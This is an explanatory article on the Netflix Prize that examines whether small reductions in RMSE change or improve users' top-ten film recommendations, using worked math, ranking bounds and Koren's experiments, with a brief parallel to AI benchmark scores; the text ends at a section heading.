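# Whether a small gap in average error matters to users: RMSE, top-ten recommendations and aggregate scores for AI systems

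## What did the Netflix Prize measure, and why was the measure disputed?

The Netflix Prize was a public contest to improve the software that recommended films to Netflix customers. Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, opened the contest in October 2006 and paid the winning team $1 million in September 2009. Thousands of teams entered, and they were ranked only by the average error in their predictions of the star ratings that customers had given to films. Over three years, the best teams achieved an error a tenth lower than that of Netflix's own software, and by the end they were competing over hundredths of a percent. Contestants and critics argued about whether any customer would notice. The argument matters beyond films because developers now rank AI systems in a similar way, by averaging results over a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

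### From predicted stars to a list of ten

A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will like and selects items to show. Netflix's system, Cinematch, used the ratings a customer had given to some films, from one to five stars, to predict how many stars that customer would give to others. Netflix based its recommendations on those predictions.

The last step in recommending items is usually to sort them. As Jahrer, Töscher and Legenstein describe in *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender System*, the system predicts a score for every item available to a user, sorts the items from highest score to lowest and takes those at the top. The result is a top-N list, the N items ranked highest for that user (papers also write "top-K"). The items being sorted are called the candidate set. The list depends only on the order of the scores, so adding half a star to every prediction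 would leave the user with the same ten films. Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010) point out in *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* that many commercial systems show their best bets but hide the predicted ratings. Users of those systems never learn whether a film at the top had a predicted rating of 4.6 or 4.9.

Netflix, however, scored contestants on the predicted ratings themselves. The measure was the root mean squared error, or RMSE: the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. In symbols,

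$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,i)} \left(\hat{r}_{ui} - r_{ui}\right)^2}$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the rating that user $u$ gave film $i$, $\hat{r}_{ui}$ is the prediction, and the sum runs over all $n$ ratings in the test. Here is an invented case with one user and four films:

| Film | Actual rating | Predicted rating | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
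| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared errors add up to 4.5. Their average is 1.125, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is about 1.06 stars. The average error, ignoring signs, is 0.75 stars. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors more weight. Film D accounts for 4 of the 4.5 total.

### A contest inside a tenth of a star

Netflix (2006) released the contest rules along with more than 100 million ratings that customers had given between October 1998 and December 2005. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger and colleagues, 2012) reports that the data covered 480,189 users and 17,770 films. Contestants got the title and release year of each film and the date of each rating, but no other information about the customers. They had to predict 2.8 million further ratings, which Netflix held back.

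Netflix divided the withheld ratings at random into two parts. A public leaderboard showed each team's RMSE on the "quiz" part. Netflix kept the RMSE on the "test" part secret and used it to decide the prize, so that nobody could win by tuning predictions to the leaderboard. The rules also let Netflix assess the submitted predictions in other ways, but those assessments could not affect who qualified for a prize.

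The choice of ratings to average also shaped what the contest measured. Netflix drew the withheld ratings from each customer's most recent ones. Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, noted that they included many more ratings from people who rate little, which made them harder to predict than the training data. Every withheld rating was for a film the customer had rated, so the contest did not test predictions for the thousands of other films that a recommender has to sort through when it builds a list.

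The scores on the quiz set formed a ladder:

| Source of the predictions | RMSE (quiz set) | Compared with Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Random whole numbers from 1 to 5 | 1.93 | 103% worse |
| The average rating of each film | 1.0540 | 10.8% worse |
| Cinematch at the start of the contest | 0.9514 | – |
| Winner of the 2007 Progress Prize | 0.8712 | 8.4% better |
| Winner of the 2008 Progress Prize | 0.8616 | 9.4% better |
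| Target for the Grand Prize | 0.8563 | 10% better |
| Winner of the Grand Prize | 0.8554 | 10.1% better |

The score for random guesses comes from *Netflix: Winners and Losers* (Lathia, 2007). Lathia submitted the output of a random number generator to see how badly it would do. Feuerverger and colleagues collected most of the other figures. The formal target was 0.8572 on the secret test set, 10% below Cinematch's score of 0.9525 on that set. A 10% reduction from Cinematch's quiz score gives 0.8563. The Progress Prizes were annual awards of $50,000 for the best result so far.

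The film averages are the baseline to compare against, because they give every customer the same prediction for the same film. The winning entry's error was 0.20 stars lower than that baseline's, and Cinematch had already achieved half of that reduction before the contest began. The winner therefore improved on Cinematch by about a tenth of a star, and each 1% improvement was worth about a hundredth of a star.

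RMSE on the quiz set is an aggregate score, one number that summarises results over many cases, here about 1.4 million predictions. It is also a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. In its rules, Netflix described its business as "connecting people to the movies they love" and expected that a much better approach could make a big difference to customers. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) stated more firmly that the better the system predicts likes and dislikes, the more customers will enjoy the films they watch and the longer they will keep subscribing. It presented this as a premise, without measurements to support it. Three of its four writers were contestants, and the fourth, Jim Bennett, worked for Netflix.

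Later writers sometimes treated the prize itself as evidence that even small gains in RMSE are valuable. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2014), a paper on recommending events, quotes a 2010 paper in which Arazy and colleagues make this argument, citing Netflix's offer of a million dollars for a 10% improvement. The argument is circular, because the size of the prize shows what Netflix hoped for in 2006, before anyone had won.

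### The dispute

Some researchers doubted accuracy measures before the contest began. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, a widely used survey of evaluation methods by Herlocker and colleagues (2004), reported that a few researchers thought user satisfaction was what ultimately mattered and everything else was a detail. The survey added that commercial systems measure satisfaction by counting the products that people buy and do not return. In *Being accurate is not enough*, McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) went further and called the field's focus on accuracy "detrimental", because the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful, though they described their arguments as informal. The Netflix Prize's money and leaderboard made the question hard to ignore.

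In July 2007, 300 days into the contest, the blogger Tom Slee estimated how much customers would gain. He assumed that prediction errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, while noting that they don't. On that assumption, a system with an RMSE of 1.0 would predict within one star of the customer's actual rating about 70% of the time, and a system at the prize target would do so about 76% of the time. For ten recommended films, the number of good predictions would rise from 7 to 7.6. Slee considered this a fine technical achievement but not a revolution for customers. He started from a round number that was somewhat worse than Cinematch's RMSE. The same calculation with Cinematch's own score gives 71%, so reaching the prize target would add about five percentage points.

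Some of Slee's readers told him that rating systems were useless, others that they worked well, and others that a small difference in accuracy might matter a lot to a user. In *Another Few Words on Netflix*, Slee (2007) wrote that he knew of very little evidence for or against any of these impressions.

The estimate also has a flaw unrelated to bell curves. It counts how often the predicted rating is close to the actual rating, but a customer looking at a list of ten films only needs the right films to be on it. Koren instead looked at the order in which a system ranks films. In December 2007, Slee added a note to his post accepting that Koren's approach was more appropriate and gave much more encouraging results.

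The engineer Greg Linden also started from the list but reached the opposite conclusion about RMSE. His essay, on the website of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, begins with two errors of the same size. A system predicts 3.5 stars for a film you would give 4.5, or 2.5 stars for a film you would give 3.5. RMSE penalises the two equally, but the first error may make you miss a film you would have loved, while the second slightly misjudges a film you were lukewarm about. Linden argued that a system making a top-N list has to find ten films people will love, so it does not matter whether it can tell the films they hate from those they are indifferent to.

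The four films in the table above illustrate this. The system there made its one big error on film D, which the user disliked, and still put all four films in the right order. Suppose another system predicts 3, 4, 3.5 and 1.5 for the same films. Its errors are the same sizes, with the two-star miss now on film A, so its RMSE is also 1.06. But it ranks film A, the user's favourite, third.

Linden also worried, in his blog post *bellkor ensemble for recommendations* (2007), that the winning algorithm might be poor at recommending films because its makers had optimised it so heavily for one data set and one measure. The leading entry at that point blended 107 separate sets of predictions. *Netflix: an interesting Machine Learning game, but is it good science?* (Lemire, 2007) quoted Linden's concern with sympathy. Daniel Lemire, who had published on recommender algorithms himself, thought that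 improving accuracy on some metric was a game that "got old circa 2000", and he feared that the contest would produce more tuning than insight.

Koren replied in the comments under Lemire's post. His team had just won the first Progress Prize with an improvement of 8.43% (KDnuggets, 2007, *Netflix 2007 Progress Prize goes to team KorBell*). He called RMSE an excellent choice but complained that its square root makes progress look small. The team's 8.43% cut in RMSE is indeed a 16% cut in the average squared error. Koren wrote that better accuracy "will definitely have an impact on user experience" and cited his team's own studies, in which an 8% drop in RMSE meant a very significant improvement in the quality of top-K recommendations.

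Koren's example is about lists, but he used it to support a claim about users without commenting on the difference. An effect at 8% also doesn't show what happens at 1%.

The better-known claim, according to later summaries, is that an improvement of as little as 1% in RMSE makes a significant difference to the ranking of a user's ten most recommended films. It comes from "How useful is a lower RMSE?", a post Koren wrote on the contest's forum on 18 December 2007. Most people now know it from the summaries, which omit how many of the ten films change and whether the new ones are any better than those they replace. The experiment on the quality of top-K lists that Koren published in 2008 is a firmer basis for judging him than the summaries.

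Koren also defended the contest on grounds that did not depend on users. In *Three levels of addressing the Netflix Prize*, a guest post written when the best entry was 9.12% ahead of Cinematch, he argued that researchers could no longer get away with beating a mediocre algorithm on a toy data set and now had to measure their ideas against the best known results on "an objective yardstick". This is a good argument for having a common measure, but it would support many measures besides RMSE, and the readers who commented on the post mostly criticised the choice of measure. One of them, a Netflix customer, got little out of predicted ratings and preferred friends who could explain why he would like a film. Another asked whether the aim was to lower RMSE or to help Netflix rent more films. A third pointed out that a single predicted number does not show how uncertain the prediction is. For example,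 a film predicted at 4.0, give or take 1.0, is listed above one predicted at 3.5, give or take 0.2, even though the customer is more likely to dislike the first.

Jahrer and colleagues defended RMSE on practical grounds, calling it "a perfect measure in a competition due to the smooth behavior". Two of the three, Michael Jahrer and Andreas Töscher, belonged to the team that won the Grand Prize, so they had no obvious reason to disparage the measure. By smooth, they meant that a slight change in any prediction produces a slight change in the score. An algorithm can therefore improve through many small adjustments, and a leaderboard can register each gain. For judging a top-K recommender, however, they considered other measures more appropriate, naming average rank and hit rate. Hit rate, also called recall at N, is the share of items a user is known to like that reach the top-N list. For a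 top-ten list, it changes only when one of those items moves into or out of the top ten, which makes it harder to optimise than RMSE but much closer to what the user sees.

Koren came to a similar view. In a 2010 paper, he, Cremonesi and Turrin called error measures such as RMSE "not a natural fit" for evaluating top-N lists. Two years later, Xavier Amatriain of Netflix helped organise a workshop in Dublin subtitled "Beyond RMSE". In the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Recommendation Utility Evaluation* (2012), Amatriain, Castells and colleagues wrote that rating error had been by far the dominant method of offline evaluation (testing on stored data without showing users the output). They also saw a general consensus that it was far from enough by itself.

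### Three claims in one

Much of the quarrel comes from packing three claims into the sentence "a small gain in RMSE matters".

1. **The list changes.** Two systems with slightly different RMSEs put different films in a user's top ten. To check this, it is enough to compare the two lists. Nobody needs to know what the user thinks of the films.
2. **The list gets better.** The system with the lower RMSE puts more films that the user likes in the top ten. Checking this takes ratings that the system has not seen, and a measure such as hit rate.
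3. **The user benefits.** People choose better films, enjoy them more or stay subscribed longer. Stored ratings cannot settle this. It takes an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a service and compares outcomes, or some other study of what people do and how satisfied they are.

A change to the list can make it worse or just replace one good film with another. Even a better list may not benefit the user, who may have planned to watch the new film anyway, or may care more about a fast website, explanations for the recommendations and some variety, all of which Linden listed at the end of his essay.

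The 1% claim, as the summaries give it, is about how the lists change. Koren's answer to Lemire offered evidence that the lists got better, but only asserted that users benefited. Netflix offered the million dollars to achieve that benefit, which had the least evidence behind it. In July 2009, with the contest nearly over, Lemire wrote in *After Netflix?* that researchers still needed to study, among other things, how a 10% gain in accuracy affects user satisfaction, and asked how they should study it.

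## How can a small gap in average error reorder a top-ten list?

It is plausible that a 1% improvement in RMSE, about a hundredth of a star, can push films off a top-ten list. The gap between two RMSEs only shows how much larger one system's errors are on average. The two systems' predictions for a particular film can differ by much more, and the films competing for the last places on a list usually have very similar predicted ratings.

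### Equally large errors on different films

Take two invented systems, A and B, and a test set of ratings. A system's error on a rating, $e$, is its prediction $\hat{r}$ minus the actual rating $r$. Both systems face the same actual rating, so it cancels when you subtract one error from the other:

$$e_A - e_B = (\hat{r}_A - r) - (\hat{r}_B - r) = \hat{r}_A - \hat{r}_B$$

The difference between the errors is therefore the difference between the predictions. Now square it and average over the whole test set. The average of $e_A^2$ is the square of A's RMSE, $a^2$, and the average of $e_B^2$ is $b^2$. Squaring also produces the product $e_A e_B$, whose average we can write as $cab$. The number $c$ is the uncentred correlation of the errors. It is 1 if B's errors are always the same positive multiple of A's, and 0 if the products average out to nothing. ("Uncentred" means that, unlike in an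 ordinary correlation, nobody subtracts the average error first.) The root mean square difference between the two systems' predictions is then

$$D = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2 - 2cab}$$

Suppose A has an RMSE of 0.900, B has an RMSE of 0.891 (1% lower), and their errors are very similar, with $c = 0.98$. Then $D^2$ is 0.810 + 0.794 − 1.572, or about 0.032, and $D$ is about 0.18 stars. Their predictions typically differ by about twenty times the 0.009-star gap between their RMSEs.

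Rearranging the formula shows where the 0.18 comes from:

$$D^2 = (a-b)^2 + 2ab(1-c)$$

The gap between the RMSEs contributes 0.009², which is a quarter of one percent of the total. The rest comes from $c$ being slightly below 1. If B had the same RMSE as A, their predictions would still be 0.18 stars apart. So a 1% improvement can reorder a list mainly because the systems err on different films, which can also happen when their RMSEs are equal. Two AI models with the same accuracy on a benchmark can likewise fail on different questions.

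The value 0.98 is an assumption. Two good systems will share much of their error because neither can predict a customer's whims. The Netflix contestants could check whether the errors differed at all by blending the predictions. In the invented case, mixing one part of A's predictions with three parts of B's gives an RMSE of 0.8899, which is 0.0011 lower than B's alone. If $c$ were 0.99 or higher, no weighted average of the two would beat B.

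Late in the contest, a difference of 0.0011 in RMSE was large. Sill (2010), in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, recalls an alliance of teams that offered newcomers almost $7,000 of the prize for every 0.0001 they took off its RMSE. In the same article, Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who set the contest as a class project at Caltech, explains that he graded each team on how much its algorithm improved the class's blend. He wanted the teams to try different techniques, because blending nearly identical models would gain little. The leading entries kept improving by blending many models, so the errors of those models must have differed enough for blending to help.

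Sill also built a system that looked for pairs of films where customers who liked one tended to dislike the other, so a customer who hated *Rambo III* might be recommended *Annie Hall*. Most systems of its type look for films whose ratings rise and fall together. The RMSE of Sill's system was 0.9570, within 0.6% of Cinematch's. Sill did not compare the two systems' lists, but it would be surprising if they matched.

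### Crowding at the cut-off

A disagreement of 0.18 stars matters if the scores of the films around tenth and eleventh place differ by less than that. Suppose system A scores all 17,770 films in the Netflix data for one user, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars. That spread is close to one reported in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, where Koren and Bell estimated how far each film's ratings tend to lie above or below the overall average and found a standard deviation of 0.48.

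Ten films are 0.056% of the catalogue. On a bell curve, that share lies more than 3.257 standard deviations above the average, which puts the cut-off about 1.63 stars above the user's average film. The gap between neighbouring films at that height is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{n\,\varphi(z)} = \frac{0.5}{17{,}770 \times 0.00198} \approx 0.014 \text{ stars}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $n$ is the number of films and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z = 3.257$. In other words, there are about 70 films per star near the cut-off, so they lie about a seventieth of a star apart.

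The typical disagreement between A and B is thirteen times that gap. About 23 films are less than 0.18 stars below the cut-off, and seven of A's ten choices are less than 0.18 stars above it. If the systems' disagreements about different films are independent, the tenth and eleventh films swap places 48% of the time, while two films half a star apart swap only about 2% of the time.

If B's scores follow the same bell curve as A's, we can also calculate how many of the ten films the two systems have in common on average. In every row of this illustration, B's RMSE is 1% lower than A's:

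| Correlation of errors, $c$ | Typical difference between predictions (stars) | Films in both top tens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | almost 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | about 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | about 6.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.18 | about 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | about 3 |

With the same 1% gap in RMSE, two models can produce nearly identical top-ten lists or lists that share only three films. The two RMSEs aren't enough to calculate how much the lists differ, so finding out requires comparing the lists, or at least the predictions.

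The bell curve is a convenient approximation that fits worst for the highest scores. With the averages that Koren and Bell give, it would put the tenth film at almost exactly five stars and about eight films above the maximum. Real scores have less room near the maximum, so the leading films may be even closer together. The calculation also assumes that A and B disagree equally about all films. They may agree closely about famous films with thousands of ratings and disagree mostly about obscure ones, in which case the effect on the list depends on which kind of film is near the top. Errors may also differ for films that customers never rated.

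Lists stay stable when the systems share nearly all their errors, as in the top rows of the table, or when there is a wide gap below the films a user likes best. Someone whose ten favourites all score half a star above everything else will get much the same ten from either system. First place is also more stable than tenth, because even on the bell curve the top two films are about 0.12 stars apart. Cutting the catalogue from 17,770 films to 1,000 helps only a little, widening the gap at the cut-off to about 0.02 stars.

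Experiments have found this kind of instability in real recommenders, although these systems predict a user's next choice instead of a star rating. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) trained four such systems on records of music plays, check-ins at places, Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts. It then deleted, added or replaced one randomly chosen record out of the hundred thousand or more in the data and retrained the systems with everything else unchanged, including the random numbers used in training. In the reported comparison for a deleted record, recall at 10 changed by at most 0.0032. Yet the rankings changed for all users, including those with no connection to the altered record. On a scale where identical rankings score 1 and shuffled ones score about 0.5, most comparisons scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and some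 scored below 0.6.

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a changed record slightly alters the model's parameters, which alters every later step of training, so the difference grows. Second, training only rewards the system for placing the correct next item high, so the order of the other items can change without lowering the score. RMSE is stricter in this respect because it penalises an error on every film in the test, but it also doesn't measure which films change places because of an error.

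Changing only the random starting point of training can reorder a system's recommendations. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) compared systems trained twice on the same data from different starting points. Their accuracy scores almost always differed by less than 1%, but their rankings differed considerably.

### A lower RMSE with the same list

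The reverse also happens: RMSE can fall a long way while the list stays exactly as it was, because adding a constant to all of one user's predictions changes every error but not the order. To see how much of a user's error is of this harmless kind, split it in two:

$$\text{RMSE}_u^2 = (\text{mean error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

The mean error shows whether the system's predicted ratings are too high or too low for this user overall. Only differences in error from film to film can change the order, and the variance measures the size of those differences.

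For the invented user with four films, the system's errors were −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2 stars. The mean error is 0.5 stars, so the average squared error of 1.125 splits into 0.25 from the mean error and 0.875 from the variance. Subtracting half a star from every prediction removes the first part, but the user still gets the same films in the same order. The RMSE falls from 1.06 to 0.94, a 12% improvement, which is more than Netflix required for its million-dollar prize.

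Customers differ in how generously they rate. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, gives the example of Joe, a critical customer who rates films 0.3 stars lower than average. If the average rating is 3.7 and *Titanic* tends to get half a star more than that, a simple baseline predicts that Joe will give it 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. The half star moves *Titanic* up Joe's list, but the 0.3 is subtracted from every film's prediction, so it doesn't change their order.

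According to Koren and Bell, these user offsets had a standard deviation of 0.41 stars in the Netflix data. Leaving them out would add about 0.41², or 0.17, to a system's average squared error, which would raise an RMSE of 0.96 to about 1.04. Putting them back would then lower the RMSE by 8%, almost as large an improvement as the one that won the first Progress Prize, but it wouldn't change the order of films in any user's list.

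Koren measured how accurately offsets alone could predict ratings, without any information about personal taste. In his simplest version, each film's offset could change about every ten weeks, and each customer's offset could drift over time. The customer's offset could also take a separate value for each day, because the ratings people give in one sitting tend to cluster around a single value. On any given day, this model puts the films in the same order for everybody. Its RMSE was 0.9605. Allowing for customers who use more or less of the five-star scale lowered the RMSE to 0.9555, less than half a percent worse than Cinematch.

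Then Koren added the number of films the customer had rated on the same day, and the RMSE dropped to 0.9278, which is 2.5% better than Cinematch. The model still contained nothing about which films suit which customer, and Koren wrote that a baseline like this "cannot yield personalized recommendations on its own", however accurate it is. He suspected that the last gain came from the way people rate many films at once. Long after seeing a film, people who loved it may remember to rate it while those who disliked it have forgotten it. For a notoriously bad film, the reverse may happen. If so, the extra accuracy reflects who remembers to rate a film, and Koren thought a recommender should filter this effect out.

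The offsets can still improve the order of recommendations indirectly. Koren modelled them so carefully because they clean the data that the rest of the system learns from. Once the model has accounted for a customer's good mood on one day, it is less likely to treat that day's high ratings as a sign of lasting taste. But a correction that only shifts all of Joe's predictions can lower RMSE as much as one that finds Joe a better film.

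Part of the 0.18-star difference between A and B may consist of such shifts. If so, the systems' lists would overlap more than the table above shows.

### How much a low RMSE guarantees

So two systems can have different RMSEs but rank films in the same order, or have the same RMSE but rank them differently. A given RMSE still limits how bad a list can be, because a system with no error would rank every film correctly.

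Suppose a system chooses $k$ films for a user out of $n$. Let $S$ be the films it chooses, those with the highest predictions, and let $T$ be the $k$ films the user would actually rate highest. The predictions in $S$ add up to at least as much as those in $T$, because that is how the system chose $S$. It follows that

$$\sum_{T} r - \sum_{S} r \;\le\; \sum_{T} (r - \hat{r}) + \sum_{S} (\hat{r} - r)$$

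On the left is the total rating that the user loses by getting $S$ instead of $T$. On the right are errors only: the amounts by which the system underrated the best films and overrated its own choices. Films that appear in both lists cancel, which leaves at most $2k$ errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $2k$ numbers can add up to at most $\sqrt{2k}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. And the squared errors on all $n$ films add up to $n \times \text{RMSE}^2$. Dividing by $k$ gives the loss per recommended film:

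$$\text{average rating lost} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2n}{k}} \times \text{RMSE}$$

Here RMSE means this user's error over all $n$ films, including those the user never rated. For ten films out of 17,770 and an RMSE of 0.87, the bound is 59.6 × 0.87, or about 52 stars. On a scale from one to five, a list can lose at most four stars, so the bound guarantees nothing. Cutting the RMSE by 1% lowers the bound only to about 51.

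The bound is so high because it allows all the error to fall on the twenty films that matter, which would take an impossible error of 26 stars on each in a five-star system. But a much smaller error can still ruin a list if it falls on the wrong films. For example, a user might give five stars to ten films and one star to all the others. If a system predicts 2.9 for the ten favourites, 3 for ten of the bad films, and exactly 1 for the remaining 17,750, its RMSE over the catalogue is 0.07, less than a twelfth of the winning entry's. Yet the user would give one star to every film in its top ten.

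This is a constructed worst case, and real errors are spread more widely. The guarantee also becomes useful when there are fewer films to choose from. For ten films out of twenty, the bound is twice the RMSE, or 1.74 stars for an RMSE of 0.87.

The bound is a special case of a published theorem. In *Subset Ranking Using Regression*, Cossock and Zhang (2006) studied whether a search engine can rank pages well by predicting a grade for each page and sorting the predictions. They scored rankings by discounted cumulated gain (DCG), which adds up the grades of the listed items and gives higher positions more weight. Their longer paper, *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*, proves that the loss in DCG cannot exceed a multiple of the prediction error. If the first $k$ positions each have a weight of $1/k$ and the rest have none, DCG is the average grade of the list and the theorem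 gives the bound above. Cossock and Zhang, however, measure the error against an item's expected grade, so the randomness of individual ratings doesn't count.

Their theorem shows that the ranking approaches the best possible one as the prediction error goes to zero, which can happen with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. For practical use, however, they considered plain squared error inadequate when there are many items and only the top ones matter, because it weights errors on irrelevant pages as heavily as errors on relevant ones. They proved a second bound that requires accurate predictions only for the top items. Predictions for the other items can be badly wrong, provided that the system does not overrate those items enough to put them in the list.

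That result supports Greg Linden's complaint that a recommender doesn't need to distinguish films people hate from films they are indifferent to, but it also implies that the system must recognise that neither kind belongs on the list. In Cossock and Zhang's small example, with two good items and one bad one, an error on the bad item counts twice as much as an error on either good one, because the bad item can displace both.

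They suggested changing the error measure accordingly. One version gives more weight to items near the top and penalises the prediction for a low-ranked item only if it exceeds a threshold. Yahoo, their employer, used a variant in its search engine, and they report a substantial improvement in DCG after the company introduced a ranking system based on machine learning. Another version shifts all the predictions for a search by whichever constant fits best before calculating the error. If this were applied to films, a model would get no credit for learning that Joe is a harsh critic.

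Limiting the largest error would give a far stronger guarantee than limiting the average. If no prediction is off by more than a tenth of a star, a top-ten list is at most 0.2 stars per film worse than the best possible list, however long the catalogue is. But as Cossock and Zhang note, fitting a model by least squares cannot ensure a small largest error.

Later theory for a simpler problem has a similar weakness. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) considers two kinds of items, such as films a user likes and films the user doesn't. A system estimates the probability that the user likes each film and sorts the films by it. The avoidable share of wrongly ordered pairs is at most the average error of those probabilities divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of liked films. If the user likes one film in a hundred, this division multiplies the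 error by about 101. An average error of one percentage point then gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Even a useful guarantee would cover pairs from the whole catalogue, not the top ten in particular.

Researchers still train many recommenders on squared error. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) explains that ranking measures change in jumps, which makes them hard to optimise directly. It states that minimising squared error is "not theoretically consistent" with the best ranking, but that empirical studies have found the two to be strongly correlated. This is compatible with Cossock and Zhang's theorem, because the theorem gives the best ranking only in the limit and real models never reach zero error. Among imperfect models, the one with the lowest squared error need not have the best ranking, though it often may.

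The field has moved from predicting ratings towards making ranked lists. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe two ways to make such a list. A system can sort items by their predicted ratings, as Netflix did, or it can be trained to optimise the order itself.

### Different lists, similar results

A drug discovery study shows how much a top-ten list can change without clearly getting better. In *From Benchmarks to the Bench*, Qiu, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model three times to predict which molecules act on which proteins, changing only the random numbers used in training. The three versions scored between 0.9076 and 0.9218 on the test data, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then used each version to pick the ten most promising molecules for each protein from a catalogue of 468. On average, two versions shared only 2.2 of the ten. Tied scores could not explain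 this, since breaking ties at random within one version left 9.94 of the ten unchanged.

Laboratory measurements were available for 70 of the molecules and 65 of the proteins, so Qiu and colleagues could check which version had found more working molecules among its top five choices for each protein. The number of working molecules for a given protein often differed between versions, but the differences largely cancelled out, and no version had a clear advantage on average. The researchers could not conclude that the versions were equally good, because the measurements could not rule out a real difference in either direction. A chemist following one version instead of another would have tested mostly different molecules, with no good reason to expect more of them to work.

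## Do small reductions in RMSE put better films at the top?

The main evidence that a lower RMSE makes a list better, and not just different, is an experiment in Koren's *Factorization meets the neighborhood* (2008). His most accurate method had an RMSE 1.7% lower than a standard one and was over 50% more likely to put a customer's favourite film first. But the relationship was inconsistent. A much larger reduction in RMSE elsewhere in the experiment made little difference to the ranking, and two methods whose RMSEs differed by about 1% ranked films almost equally well.

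### One favourite against a thousand random films

Koren was struck by the narrow range of RMSEs. After 3,400 teams had worked for 20 months, the best blend of methods had an RMSE less than 20% below that of predicting each film's average rating. He asked what a reduction of, say, 10% would do for users, and whether a slightly lower RMSE could bring "completely different and better recommendations". He considered this question central to justifying research on accuracy.

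The question was about users, but the data only allowed him to measure the quality of a list. Netflix had published some ratings for contestants to check their models on, and 384,573 of them were five-star ratings. Koren treated each of these as a film the customer was known to like. Suppose one of them was a customer's five stars for *Titanic*. Koren picked 1,000 other films at random, predicted the customer's rating for all 1,001 and sorted them. If *Titanic* came first, a system recommending one film out of the 1,001 would have chosen it. He did this for every five-star rating and for five methods:

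| Method | Basis of the prediction | RMSE | Favourite ahead of all 1,000 films | Favourite in the best 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film average | The film's average rating, the same for every customer | 1.053 | under 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Correlation neighbourhood | The customer's ratings of similar films, weighted by similarity | 0.9406 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Weighted neighbourhood | The same, with weights fitted together to predict as well as possible | 0.9107 | about 4.3% | 10.7% |
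| SVD | 100 numbers for each customer and 100 for each film, learned from the ratings | 0.9025 | about 4.3% | 11.5% |
| Integrated model | A model like SVD combined with a neighbourhood model | 0.8870 | 6.7% | 15.7% |

SVD stands for singular value decomposition, the technique behind the method. The first two figures for first place follow from Koren's remarks that the integrated model was more than three times as likely to put the favourite first as the film average, and 2.8 times as likely as the correlation neighbourhood. The last column counts favourites with at most two random films ahead of them. The first-place and last columns are hit rates for lists of one and three films, respectively, chosen from 1,001 candidates.

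In a random order, a favourite would come first about once in a thousand times. The integrated model put it first 67 times as often, though it still placed at least one random film ahead of the favourite in 93% of cases. Koren wrote that he was "encouraged, even somewhat surprised", because the differences in RMSE had not led him to expect such a large gain. He concluded that small improvements in RMSE evidently produce significant improvements in the top K.

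### An uneven exchange rate

RMSE got the order of the methods right. No method with a lower RMSE did worse at putting favourites near the top. But the size of a reduction in RMSE was a poor guide to how much the list improved:

| Change of method | Reduction in RMSE | Favourites in the best 0.2% | Extra percentage points per 0.01 stars of RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film average to correlation neighbourhood | 10.7% | 5.0% to 6.5% | 0.13 |
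| Correlation to weighted neighbourhood | 3.2% | 6.5% to 10.7% | 1.4 |
| Weighted neighbourhood to SVD | 0.9% | 10.7% to 11.5% | 1.0 |
| SVD to integrated model | 1.7% | 11.5% to 15.7% | 2.7 |

Each reduction of 0.01 stars in RMSE came with an improvement twenty times as large in the last row as in the first. Moving from SVD to the integrated model raised the hit rate for first place alone by 56%.

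The weak result for the correlation neighbourhood also surprised Koren, since this was the most popular approach in the research literature. He did not explain it, but a criticism of the method earlier in his paper suggests a reason. The method adjusts a film's prediction using the customer's ratings of the most similar films, and its weights always add up to one. It therefore relies fully on those ratings even if the customer has rated nothing that is really similar. That could make its predictions far too high for some obscure films. Customers seldom rate such films, so the errors would barely affect the RMSE, but they could push a favourite down the list.

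The integrated model had a lower RMSE than SVD, but it was also the only one of the five to learn from which films a customer had rated, regardless of the number of stars. Koren and Bell later linked the value of this information to people deliberately choosing what to rate. The ratings are missing not at random, meaning that whether the data include a rating depends on what the rating would have been, as when people mostly rate films they like. Koren's test compared films that a customer had chosen to rate with random films, most of which the customer had not rated. Information about people's choices may have helped more with that task than with predicting stars. If so, some of the 56% gain came from using this information, and another method with the same RMSE might not achieve the same gain.

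Koren and Bell cited the experiment as evidence that small improvements in RMSE "can have a significant impact" on the top few recommendations. That is a fair reading, because the integrated model is an example of such an impact, and one example is enough to support "can". But it doesn't show that a typical small improvement has this effect.

The experiment is also weak evidence for or against Koren's 2007 forum claim that a 1% improvement changes the top ten, because he counted hits and did not compare lists. The weighted neighbourhood and SVD were the pair with the gap closest to 1%, and each put about 4.3% of favourites first, but these could have been the same favourites or entirely different ones. Two methods can nearly tie in hits when their lists share only half their films, as in the invented example with correlated errors.

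### Easy rivals and missing favourites

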